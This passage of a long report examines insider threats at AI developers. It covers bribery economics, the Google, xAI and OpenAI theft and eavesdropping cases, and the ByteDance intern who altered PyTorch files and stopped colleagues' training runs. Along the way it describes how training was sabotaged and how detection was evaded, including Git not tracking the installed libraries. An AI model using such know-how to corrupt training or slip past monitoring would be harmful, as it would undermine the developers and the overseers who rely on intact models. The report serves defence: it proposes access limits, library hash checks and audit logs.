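Coercion may also be more common than the counts suggest. Herbig's figures could list someone who was both threatened and paid as motivated by money. Like spying for a cause, coercion through a threat to a parent abroad leaves no payment to trace. The coerced person also has a strong reason to stay silent, because reporting the threat could put the parent in more danger.

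A bribe can also turn into blackmail. By May 2025 the C&M worker had already sold his password, so the buyers could have threatened to expose him if he refused their next request. The police describe a second payment and no threat, but he was in a poor position to refuse. Companies have good reason to be lenient with employees who report an approach late, or after accepting something small, because an employee who expects to be fired for admitting it may decide that complying with the next request is safer.

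### What AI companies tell their staff

OpenAI trains employees with a scenario about a spy at a San Francisco playground, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, which does not report it as an actual incident. In the scenario, the spy keeps turning up with a child, makes small talk with an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work.

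The company also warns that outsiders may offer staff money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. In one training story, a foreign intelligence operation sent a blond woman with Champagne to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

OpenAI asks staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case an outsider has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. It gave this advice before one of its employees was arrested in October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The advice about logos makes sense given the C&M case, where the strangers in the bar already knew who employed their target.

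The warnings are evidence of what the companies fear, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tries to recruit their staff, because the companies have not published a count of reported approaches. There is also no good evidence that training works. The head of the FBI's Las Vegas office credited "community outreach" for the outcome at Tesla, but the employee might have reported Kriuchkov anyway.

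Training probably helps least against outsiders who befriend employees to get information. An offer of cash for a password is obviously wrong, but a new friend may do nothing suspicious for months. Employees can't report everyone who asks what they do for a living, so a more useful rule would be to report anyone who returns to a confidential subject after the employee has declined to discuss it, or who offers money, gifts or a job in exchange for information.

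Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider threats, told the Journal that employers traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust what the person does afterward, which can miss threats that develop later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but Jaros and colleagues' finding that most offenders turned after they were hired supports it. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, told Axios that AI companies should begin by listing their confidential data and who can reach it. The list would show which employees an outsider is most likely to approach.

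### Who wants the sabotage and who wants the money

So far, outsiders seem to use bribery mainly to steal, which fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that corrupting a model earns criminals little money. They see serious obstacles even to biasing a model's financial advice and trading on the result. The criminal cannot predict how much the model will sway real trades, has to buy at the right moment, and risks drawing the attention of regulators who watch for unusual trading.

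This is persuasive about most criminals today, though the C&M theft suggests a limit. Those thieves attacked a trusted system's integrity purely for money, by making it issue false orders, and they profited because the system moved money directly. As companies let AI models make payments or write banking software, corrupting a model could become profitable in the same way. A gang might also tamper with a model and extort payment for revealing what it had changed, much as Kriuchkov's group planned to demand payment for keeping data private. No public case of either is known, so both remain speculation.

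The larger problem is that the argument concerns the buyer's motive, not the employee's. A state may want a rival's model to write insecure code for political or military reasons, while the employee who makes the change may want only the money. In the Twitter case, the Saudi official wanted information about his government's critics, and Abouammo received $300,000. That case involved information, not sabotage, so it doesn't prove that states buy sabotage this way, but the buyer and the employee could have different motives in a sabotage case too.

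A simple model of the employee's decision makes the difference clearer. Suppose an employee who cares only about money will accept a bribe b if

b > p × L

where p is the chance of getting caught and L is the cost of getting caught, including prison and a lost career. If an engineer puts p at 5% and L at $10 million, any bribe above $500,000 is tempting. A gang that expects to earn $300,000 from corrupting the model cannot afford the engineer. A state that values the result at $50 million easily can. Most people also have a conscience, which raises the price or rules out a deal altogether, and these numbers are invented. But the buyer's reason for wanting the sabotage appears nowhere in the employee's side of the calculation.

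Banerjee and Aarne would probably accept much of this. They consider states the most likely attackers and say that intelligence services recruit company staff. But they list insider motives as ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance, without listing money separately. "Foreign recruitment" identifies who recruits the employee, but not why the employee agrees. A laboratory that relied on this list might watch for political extremists and resentful staff, and overlook a contented engineer who wants more money.

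The employee may not know what the buyer intends. The C&M worker sold a login and ran commands for people whose names he never learned. A state could hire intermediaries who pose as ordinary criminals or a commercial competitor. An employee who would refuse to sabotage a model for a foreign government might agree to lend a password to a rival company.

The formula also suggests that a company can deter bribery by keeping better logs, which raise p. If the engineer thought the chance of getting caught was 50%, the minimum bribe would rise from $500,000 to $5 million. Requiring a second person's approval forces the buyer to deceive or bribe someone else as well, and each extra approach is another chance for somebody to report the offer, as the Tesla employee did. If each person has a 30% chance of reporting an offer, the chance that nobody reports falls from 70% with one approach to 49% with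 two.

### Nationality as a risk factor

If foreign governments are the likeliest buyers of sabotage, a laboratory might be inclined to scrutinize their citizens more closely. Some officials in the Trump administration see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies as a security weakness and allege that some pass secrets to Beijing. The reasoning has some force, because a government can appeal to patriotism and has more power over someone whose parents live under its control. A growing share of the spies Herbig studied had divided loyalties, which lends some support, although not all of those loyalties were to another country.

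The cases in this section give little support to screening employees by citizenship. Abouammo, who sold information to Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen, as Ballotpedia's *Abouammo v. United States* notes. The C&M worker apparently dealt with a Brazilian gang in his own city. Screening by citizenship would have missed both. Citizenship is also a poor measure of exposure to pressure, because a naturalized American may have close family in China and a Chinese citizen may have none there.

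Even a strong statistical link between citizenship and offending would identify few offenders. A hypothetical laboratory has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are citizens of a country that worries its security team. If 3 of 5 future offenders come from that group, its members are six times as likely to offend as everyone else. Yet screening by citizenship would flag 997 innocent people and miss the other 2 offenders. A check for debt has the same problem, but screening by citizenship also puts a whole nationality under suspicion.

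American law limits a private employer's ability to exclude people because of their national origin or citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin in hiring, firing or conditions of work. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from being rejected because of their citizenship status, but gives less protection to people on temporary work visas. There are exceptions, for example where a job legally requires a security clearance. Export rules can also require a company to get a license before it shows controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. These rules may justify restricting a particular person's access to a particular technology, but they do not permit a laboratory to turn away everyone of Chinese origin.

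OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also depend on large numbers of foreign researchers, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Excluding Chinese researchers would slow the companies' work and could send skilled people to the competitors the exclusion was meant to hold back. Treating those who stay as suspects could make them less willing to report pressure from home, the information a security team most needs.

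Nationality may still help a company decide what support to offer. The company could brief staff on how particular governments approach their citizens abroad, and give anyone with family overseas a confidential way to ask for advice. Restrictions are better tied to access than to nationality. Anyone who can replace a model's weights should need a colleague's approval to do so, wherever they were born, because a buyer with enough money could approach any of them.

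## Secrets taken, or allegedly taken, from Google, xAI and OpenAI

The Brazilian developer who sold his login got about $2,700 for it, which would mean little to most AI engineers. The three best-known accusations of theft or eavesdropping against AI staff involve well-paid people, and none of them is publicly reported to have been paid cash for a password or a file. A jury convicted one of them, Linwei Ding of Google, in January 2026. The accusations against Xuechen Li of xAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI remain unproven.

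### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described technology used to train and run models, namely Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The secrets did not include any model's weights.

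While still at Google, Ding took roles at two Chinese start-ups without telling his employer. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, with himself as chief executive. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

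Salary alone is a poor explanation for Ding's conduct. According to the March 2024 indictment, Rongshu offered him 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. The salary came to roughly $178,000 a year, which was probably not a raise for an experienced Google engineer. Rongshu also offered him an executive title, and at Zhisuan he would be in charge. A founder's shares can become worth far more than a salary, so ambition and the wish to be rich are hard to separate.

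It is also unclear whether the job offer prompted the copying. Axios reported that Ding began taking files shortly after the offer, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates the first upload to May 21, 2022, some weeks before the reported talks with Rongshu. He may have had earlier conversations that left no record, or started copying with no particular buyer or employer in mind.

What Ding intended, and when, later decided half of the criminal case. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that on January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts because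 the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended that a foreign government would benefit when he copied the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting technical talent only in late 2023, months after the uploads in the charges.

The seven theft convictions stand. On September 1, 2026, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity had already ended his career. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports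 that Ding is appealing his conviction.

Google took more than a year and a half to discover the copying. Ding had pasted material into a note-taking program and saved it as new documents, which, according to the indictment, helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed only when he uploaded more files in December 2023, while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then cut off his access and searched its network records, which revealed a year of earlier uploads.

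Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his office badge several times so that he appeared to be at work. A badge log records only where the card was used, so a company needs camera footage or computer logins to confirm that its owner was there too.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li, a Chinese citizen with a doctorate from Stanford, joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its model, Grok, and had access to parts of all the company's technology. xAI sued him in August 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25 of that year. By some accounts, the files included xAI's entire source code.

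Li had no urgent need for cash if xAI's dates are right. The company had arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares. He received $4.7 million on July 23 and $2.2 million on July 25, the day of the alleged copying. xAI says it helped with the later sale because it wanted to keep him. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned on July 28.

On August 1, his last day, Li signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. Ten days later, xAI found the alleged copying during a routine review of logs from software that monitors data leaving the company. xAI accuses him of deleting logs and renaming files to hide the copying. It also says that he admitted taking the files in a handwritten statement and in two meetings with his lawyer present.

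That is xAI's account, and Li has said little in reply. He did not respond to The San Francisco Standard's request for comment for *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). At a hearing that September, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary order against him, but objected that parts of it could force him to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that there is also a criminal investigation. Most defense lawyers would advise silence in that situation, so his silence is not evidence of guilt.

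Judge Rita Lin barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its offer, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, and Li never started there.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Lin dismissed a first version of that suit in February 2026 and ended it for good on June 15. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or knew that he might have done so. This decided what OpenAI could be blamed for, and left open whether Li took the files. No published ruling has settled that question.

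The order that kept Li out of OpenAI made the suit against OpenAI harder to win, because he never had a chance to use xAI's files there. Even if he had, Beck Reed Riden doubts that xAI could have proved it. A rival that obtains a customer list soon calls the customers, but a stolen file is hard to trace through the training of a model. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court accepted an expert's view that the rival had progressed too fast to have developed the technology alone. AI companies release new abilities so often that this argument would be hard to make about them. A laboratory may therefore never learn what happened to a stolen file, and its own logs may be the best evidence it has.

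### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He received a $385,000 salary and $2.2 million in equity, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. OpenAI discovered it during a routine check, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Prosecutors believe Alfozan put the recorder there two days earlier.

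The conference room had no camera at the time, but AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced the accused employee. Cameras elsewhere had filmed him near the room almost a dozen times that month, although he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI used its own models to study the device and work out where it had come from, then installed a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera filmed him checking behind the television. He also left a bag unattended in another room, and staff who opened it found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

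Prosecutors have brought one charge against Alfozan, intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations with a device, which carries up to five years in prison. According to their court filings, he exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He agreed, but said he would not leave until his stock vested. Prosecutors also say that he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12 when the FBI arrested him, and that he had asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

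Investigators later reported finding 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that prosecutors accuse him of uploading some of the recordings to Dropbox and making transcripts with AI. Antena 3 reports that there were more than 160 hours of audio in total and that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, most of the recording happened before September 28 without anyone noticing, either with another device or with the same one in an earlier position.

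Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and much of the evidence that sounds like espionage has an ordinary explanation. The filing about the royal contact does not allege that this person told him to record anyone or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince*, and many engineers discuss jobs in their home countries. His lawyers told the court that his wife had to leave the United States by October 12 under immigration rules, and that the electronics in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer, which could explain the devices in his home but is a weaker explanation for a recorder hidden in a room he had no right to use.

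In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, worked for a foreign government or stolen trade secrets, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and released Alfozan on November 24 on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

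At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because a person can have a secret file without having stolen it. Federal law also requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Alfozan's lawyer confirmed his release on bond in The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to seek a delay.

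### Better prospects elsewhere

Debt is not a reported motive in any of these cases. Li had just received about $7 million, and Alfozan's lawyers put his total wealth at roughly $1 million. Reports on Ding include almost nothing about his finances before the case. A credit check would probably have raised no concern about Li or Alfozan, and higher pay would not have met an obvious need.

Three cases are far too few to show that debt is rare among AI staff who steal. They are also an unrepresentative sample, since they became public only because a company caught someone and went to court or the FBI. A laboratory that catches an indebted contractor copying files may fire the person without making the incident public.

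All three men had somewhere else to go. Ding had his own company, Li had a job at a rival, and Alfozan had an invitation to join a national project. Alfozan's outside ties were personal and official, and the Saudi consulate offered to pay his full bond. Li's only reported tie was to his next employer. It is not known why he would have wanted the files. xAI argues that they could have saved a competitor billions of dollars, but Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI never alleged that OpenAI made his job conditional on bringing them.

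An outside job offer is a poor warning sign on its own, because a laboratory that treated every offer as suspicious would mostly be investigating its best staff. The San Francisco Standard reported in 2025 that technology companies were offering AI researchers pay packages that sometimes reached nine figures over several years.

A hidden second job is rarer and easier to act on. The US rules for security clearances have separate guidelines on finances and outside activities, and the one on outside activities fits Ding's case much better. A laboratory can require employees to declare paid work and company positions elsewhere, and anyone who conceals them has broken a clear rule, whatever their reasons. Such a rule might have exposed Ding a year earlier, especially since he was pitching to investors. It would probably not have applied to Li, who had only accepted his next job, or to Alfozan,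 who was only discussing one.

### Does unvested equity deter theft?

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. A $2.2 million grant that vested evenly over four years, a common arrangement in Silicon Valley, would be worth $550,000 a year if the share price stayed the same. Alfozan's vesting schedule is not public.

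Companies offer these shares mainly to keep people, but they might also discourage theft, since an employee who is caught and fired loses them. The simple model used earlier for bribes shows how much. If V is the value of the unvested shares and p is again the chance of getting caught, then

added cost of stealing = p × V

added cost of resigning = V

Suppose V is $1.5 million and the employee thinks the chance of getting caught is 5%. The shares add $75,000 to the expected cost of stealing and $1.5 million to the cost of resigning, so they discourage an honest departure 20 times as strongly as theft. An employee who has decided to leave therefore has a good reason to delay, and keeps the same access in the meantime.

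This is close to what prosecutors allege about Alfozan, who had agreed to go to Saudi Arabia but was waiting for his stock to vest. They say he recorded OpenAI's meetings while he waited. If they are wrong, he was waiting for his shares as many engineers do before changing jobs. The unvested shares did not make him loyal in either case, and in the prosecutors' account they did not keep him from recording the meetings.

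The deterrent also disappears once the employee has been paid. xAI alleges that Li copied its files on the day he received his last payment. The timing is suggestive, but the claim comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Li may have held other shares. xAI hoped to keep him by helping him sell, but it may have made it easier for him to leave.

Companies could keep some of the deterrent by reserving the right to take back shares after a theft. Employees have reason to be wary of this, because OpenAI's exit papers once threatened departing employees' vested equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 after press reports. A clause that applied only after a court found the person liable for theft would be harder to abuse.

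As with bribes, better detection would deter theft more. If the employee thought the chance of getting caught was 50%, the same shares would add $750,000 to the expected cost of stealing without making it costlier to resign. Vesting in small monthly amounts might also help a little, because there would be no single date worth waiting for. Unvested equity probably delays departures much more than it prevents harm, and a laboratory should not count it as a security measure.

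### How the companies found out

| Case | Copying or recording began | Company noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | May 2022 | December 2023 | A later upload, then a search of old network records |
| Li (alleged) | July 25, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | Routine review of logs |
| Alfozan (alleged) | September 2026 | September 30, 2026 | Physical check of a conference room |

In each case, the company noticed an act or an object before it learned about the person's plans. Google could see files going to a personal account without knowing about Zhisuan, and OpenAI knew about the recorder before it knew whose it was.

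Such checks could be more useful if companies ran them when an employee resigns. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and Li allegedly copied files three days before he did. If xAI had reviewed Li's recent transfers in the four days between his resignation and his last day, it could have confronted him before accepting his signed certificate. But a review at departure would have come too late for most of Ding's copying, so companies also need regular checks during employment and records that go back years.

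File logs would not have revealed a recorder in a conference room, so laboratories also need to search rooms and ask why someone is repeatedly near meetings they were not invited to.

None of these cases is a proven attack on a release pipeline. Ding copied designs, xAI accuses Li of copying files, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has accused any of the three of altering a model, so a rule requiring a colleague to approve changes would not have stopped them. Limits on how much one person can read or send out of the company might have stopped Ding. Stolen source code could help someone plan sabotage later by showing which checks a harmful change would have to pass, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used these secrets that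 way.

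## The ByteDance intern who interfered with model training

Keyu Tian admits that in 2024, as an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, he stopped or froze a colleague's training runs. ByteDance and several former teammates accuse him of much more. Nobody has accused Ding, Li or Alfozan of damaging a model. Tian's is the best documented case of sabotage inside an AI developer, although most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

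Tian was a master's student at Peking University and had worked since 2021 on ByteDance's commercial technology team, which serves its advertising business. He had a bigger role than the word "intern" suggests. He was the first author of a paper on VAR, a new method of generating images. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, he also ran a project to build a text-to-image model with VAR, using more than a thousand GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

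ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024. The case became widely known in October, when people posted messages in several WeChat groups claiming that his code had spread to more than 8,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes one message that put the possible losses above "tens of millions of US dollars". ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training but called these figures "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reported that ByteDance also said the interference had not affected its commercial services or its large language models.

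### Three accounts of what Tian did

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A research project | One intern's runs | The LlamaGen and Goku projects |
| Conduct | Writing and altering code to attack training | About five stoppages | Repeated, varied interference with training |
| Reason | Discontent over the team's resources | Protest at how the intern treated others | Rivalry over computing power |

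ByteDance gave its account in an internal notice on November 5, 2024. It then sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company also wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses.

Tian told his side in a Chinese podcast released on October 12, 2026. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese article that compares the competing accounts, summarizes the podcast at length. Tian said that a new intern had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and picked on people too mild to object. He said one colleague had gone almost a whole working day without starting a job, because the intern would only kill it, and that the team complained to its manager but the problem continued. He then had GPT write a program to stop or freeze the intern's runs so that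 other people could use the machines. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying he did this about five times in roughly ten days. Tian admits that it was wrong and denies touching anyone else's experiments.

Tian's former teammates answered with a long statement on GitHub. They say the interference began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, a small image-generation project that another intern led. In April, two months after OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora, ByteDance started its own video project, Goku, which the teammates say then became Tian's main target.

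Five people signed the statement, including two joint first authors on Goku and the first author on LlamaGen. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the technology desk of the broadcaster Phoenix, reports finding online profiles for three of the witnesses that were consistent with their claimed roles. *Goku* by Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) lists all three as authors. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but they also worked on the projects that competed with Tian's for machines.

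Tian's account of how long the interference lasted is the hardest to believe. ByteDance says it lasted two months, and his teammates also contradict him, though the company's investigation probably relied on some of those teammates. 虎嗅网 adds that only stopping one person's jobs cannot explain the files the teammates describe, which made training go wrong without stopping it. That argument is strong if the files are genuine and Tian wrote them, but no published court finding has confirmed this.

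The claim that he began in March is less certain than the claim about June and July. In October 2024, anonymous accusers alleged "at least 2 months" of interference. By December, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous open letter to AI researchers, alleged five months of interference with at least two projects. The alleged period may have grown because the team matched old failures to code it found later. But people who have just discovered a saboteur may also blame him for ordinary faults.

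Tian denies that he ever lacked GPUs. The teammates say that his project and Goku had similar numbers of GPUs at first, and that the company favored Goku from June. Their account would fit ByteDance's explanation. The explanation fits LlamaGen less well, because that project used no more than 100 GPUs and can't have deprived him of many. The December letter alleges that he wanted to eliminate competing lines of research. This would explain both targets, but the letter gives no direct evidence of it.

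In all three accounts, Tian had a grievance at work, like most of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied. None of the published accounts mentions debt. In 2024, ChinaTalk raised the possibility that a competitor had paid him, but no evidence of that has appeared.

### The lawsuit and what followed

A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $69,000, for breach of contract. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg, which had seen a ruling, and adds that he also forfeited all his wages. Tian said the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the award may already include the wages. The court rejected the rest of ByteDance's claim, including its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

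The award is a poor measure of the damage because ByteDance sued for a wrongful act causing loss, but the court found a breach of contract and has not published its reasoning. The 8 million yuan claim may be a better guide, since a company has reason to ask for a generous amount in court. Even that was only about a ninth of the $10 million in damage that ByteDance denied.

Lost working time could account for a claim of 8 million yuan. The anonymous accusers of October 2024 wrote that Tian had harmed nearly 30 employees and wasted almost a quarter of a year's work. If 30 people each lost three months, they lost 7.5 years of work in total, and the claim would come to about $147,000 per year lost, before counting any computing time. The 7.5-year total is an upper estimate based on an unverified accusation, since the 30 people probably did not lose every day of that quarter.

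Tian's career recovered quickly. In December 2024 his VAR paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The organizers said they had judged only the paper's scientific value. By October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up that investors valued at about $200 million. ChinaTalk had guessed in 2024 that the culprit would "never get a job again". In the earlier model of a bribed employee's decision, L was what the employee would lose if caught. That loss may be smaller than it looks for a very talented researcher. Tian spent months expecting his career to be over, but a laboratory can't rely on that fear to deter the next person.

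### What the team saw

At first, Goku's training runs stopped every day or two, according to the former teammates. Later the team could hardly keep one running for two or three hours. Then the model's measured error began to jump so often that the experiments became useless. During the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening.

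The failures seemed random. A program might work on 99 machines and fail on one, and restarting that machine would fix it. Some results could not be reproduced, so when training recovered after a change, engineers could not tell whether the change had fixed the problem.

The team assumed that these were the ordinary faults of large training runs, which was a reasonable first guess. If n machines work together on one model, and each breaks down on average once every T days, the run stops about once every

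T / n days

Suppose a training run uses 100 machines that each fail once in 200 days. Without sabotage, the run would stop about every two days. If it stopped every two and a half hours instead, each machine would be failing about every ten days, roughly 19 times as often. A sudden increase of that size is a good reason to consider deliberate interference. But Goku was also receiving newly rented GPUs that summer, which gave the team another innocent explanation.

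LlamaGen's problem in March was smaller and ended sooner. It disappeared after the project's first author downloaded a fresh copy of a public language model that the project depended on. Nobody found out at the time what had been wrong with the old copy. Comparing the two files would have shown whether they differed, and might have started an investigation four months earlier.

Runs that finish with wrong results can do more harm than runs that crash. After a crash, engineers know they have lost time and can start again. A false result may persuade them to abandon a good idea, and they may never return to it. The December letter alleges that colleagues began to doubt their own findings, but it does not name any idea they dropped as a result.

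### Missing and late controls

People on the team could change files in one another's directories on shared storage, according to 虎嗅网, which draws on the teammates' statement. This saved them from repeatedly storing and computing the same several terabytes of material. But read-only access to each other's files would have saved the same space. That restriction would have inconvenienced the researchers very little, and its absence is hard to justify.

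Tian could also alter system libraries, which are ready-made software shared by many programs, on training machines. The important one here was PyTorch, which researchers use to train models. According to the December letter, Git, which recorded changes to the team's own code, did not track the copies of PyTorch installed on the machines. A reviewer could therefore approve every line the team wrote and still miss a change to PyTorch.

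Locking these libraries completely would hamper research, because people who train large models often have legitimate reasons to modify PyTorch. A laboratory could instead load an approved copy at the start of each run and require a colleague to review any modification. Researchers would sometimes wait hours for approval. These delays seem small next to the months Goku lost, but most teams would face them without ever having a saboteur.

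Access to colleagues' machines was too broad as well. Someone leading a thousand-GPU project has to log in to the machines that run it, but rarely needs to change those running another project. 虎嗅网 argues that permissions at ByteDance followed a person's work and had little to do with job titles. That is a sensible way to assign permissions, as long as they extend no further than the work requires. A rule that only restricted interns would have been less useful, since LlamaGen's leader was an intern too.

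Tian's account is also evidence of weak controls. If it is true, one intern used administrator rights to shut down colleagues' jobs, and another wrote a program to retaliate. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, could have enforced each project's share and blocked both interns from stopping other people's runs. The manager could also have settled the complaint. Shaw and Sellers would count that failure as the kind of poor response that makes an angry employee more dangerous.

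Tian was in the debugging chat group and attended the troubleshooting meetings throughout the search for the cause, so he could hear what his colleagues suspected. They allege that he used this knowledge to continue interfering, and write that they never considered that the person responsible might be among them. Excluding people from such meetings at the first unexplained failure would be a mistake, because the team needs everyone who understands the system. But once failures become unusually frequent, one or two people from outside the team could separately check logins and changed files while the open meetings continue, without accusing anyone.

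ByteDance's security team was looking for outside intruders and data leaks, according to 虎嗅网, so damage to a colleague's experiment fell outside its monitoring. ChinaTalk argues that such controls conflict with the freedom that helps researchers do their best work, and cites OpenAI between 2018 and 2022 as a place with loose security and exceptional results. Some of the controls would slow people down, especially review of library changes. But read-only sharing and a fair scheduler would not take away any freedom an honest researcher needs.

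### How the team found the altered files

On the morning of July 30, 2024, a team member noticed strange code in one machine's copy of PyTorch that was not in the official version. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. When the team leader asked Tian about the code, he said he had wanted to study it, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day.

The next day, another colleague found many files in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. Everyone working on the failures stopped to compare these files with the problems of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian, and he apologized at a large internal meeting.

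The altered library showed that someone had interfered, and the login records narrowed the suspects to two. The records did not show which of the two had changed the file, and Tian's explanation was possible, so the files in his directory were very important evidence. The team was somewhat lucky to find them, because the leader's question had warned Tian that the team was suspicious, and he had a night to delete them. A company in this position should copy the relevant files and logs before it questions anyone.

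PyTorch is public, so a company can routinely compute a hash of each official file and compare it with the copies on all its machines, rather than wait for a lucky discovery. If ByteDance had done this every day, it could have detected a changed library within a day instead of after two months or more. The check would need a list of approved changes, or honest researchers' edits would constantly trigger false alarms. Both the check and the audit logs would also have to run on systems that the team's own administrators could not alter.

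This check could have missed the stoppages Tian admits to, since they need not have changed any official file. The company would also need a record of who stopped each run. Login records are useful only when people have separate accounts. If the whole team had logged in under one name, the records for July 30 would not have pointed to Tian or anyone else.

### Degrading a model and secretly changing its behavior

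The alleged attacks on LlamaGen and Goku made models worse or kept them from training at all. The Chinese press often calls the case "poisoning", a word Tian rejects. In the technical sense, data poisoning means adding harmful examples to the training data so that the model learns from them. None of the three accounts includes that accusation, so Tian is right to reject the word in its technical sense.

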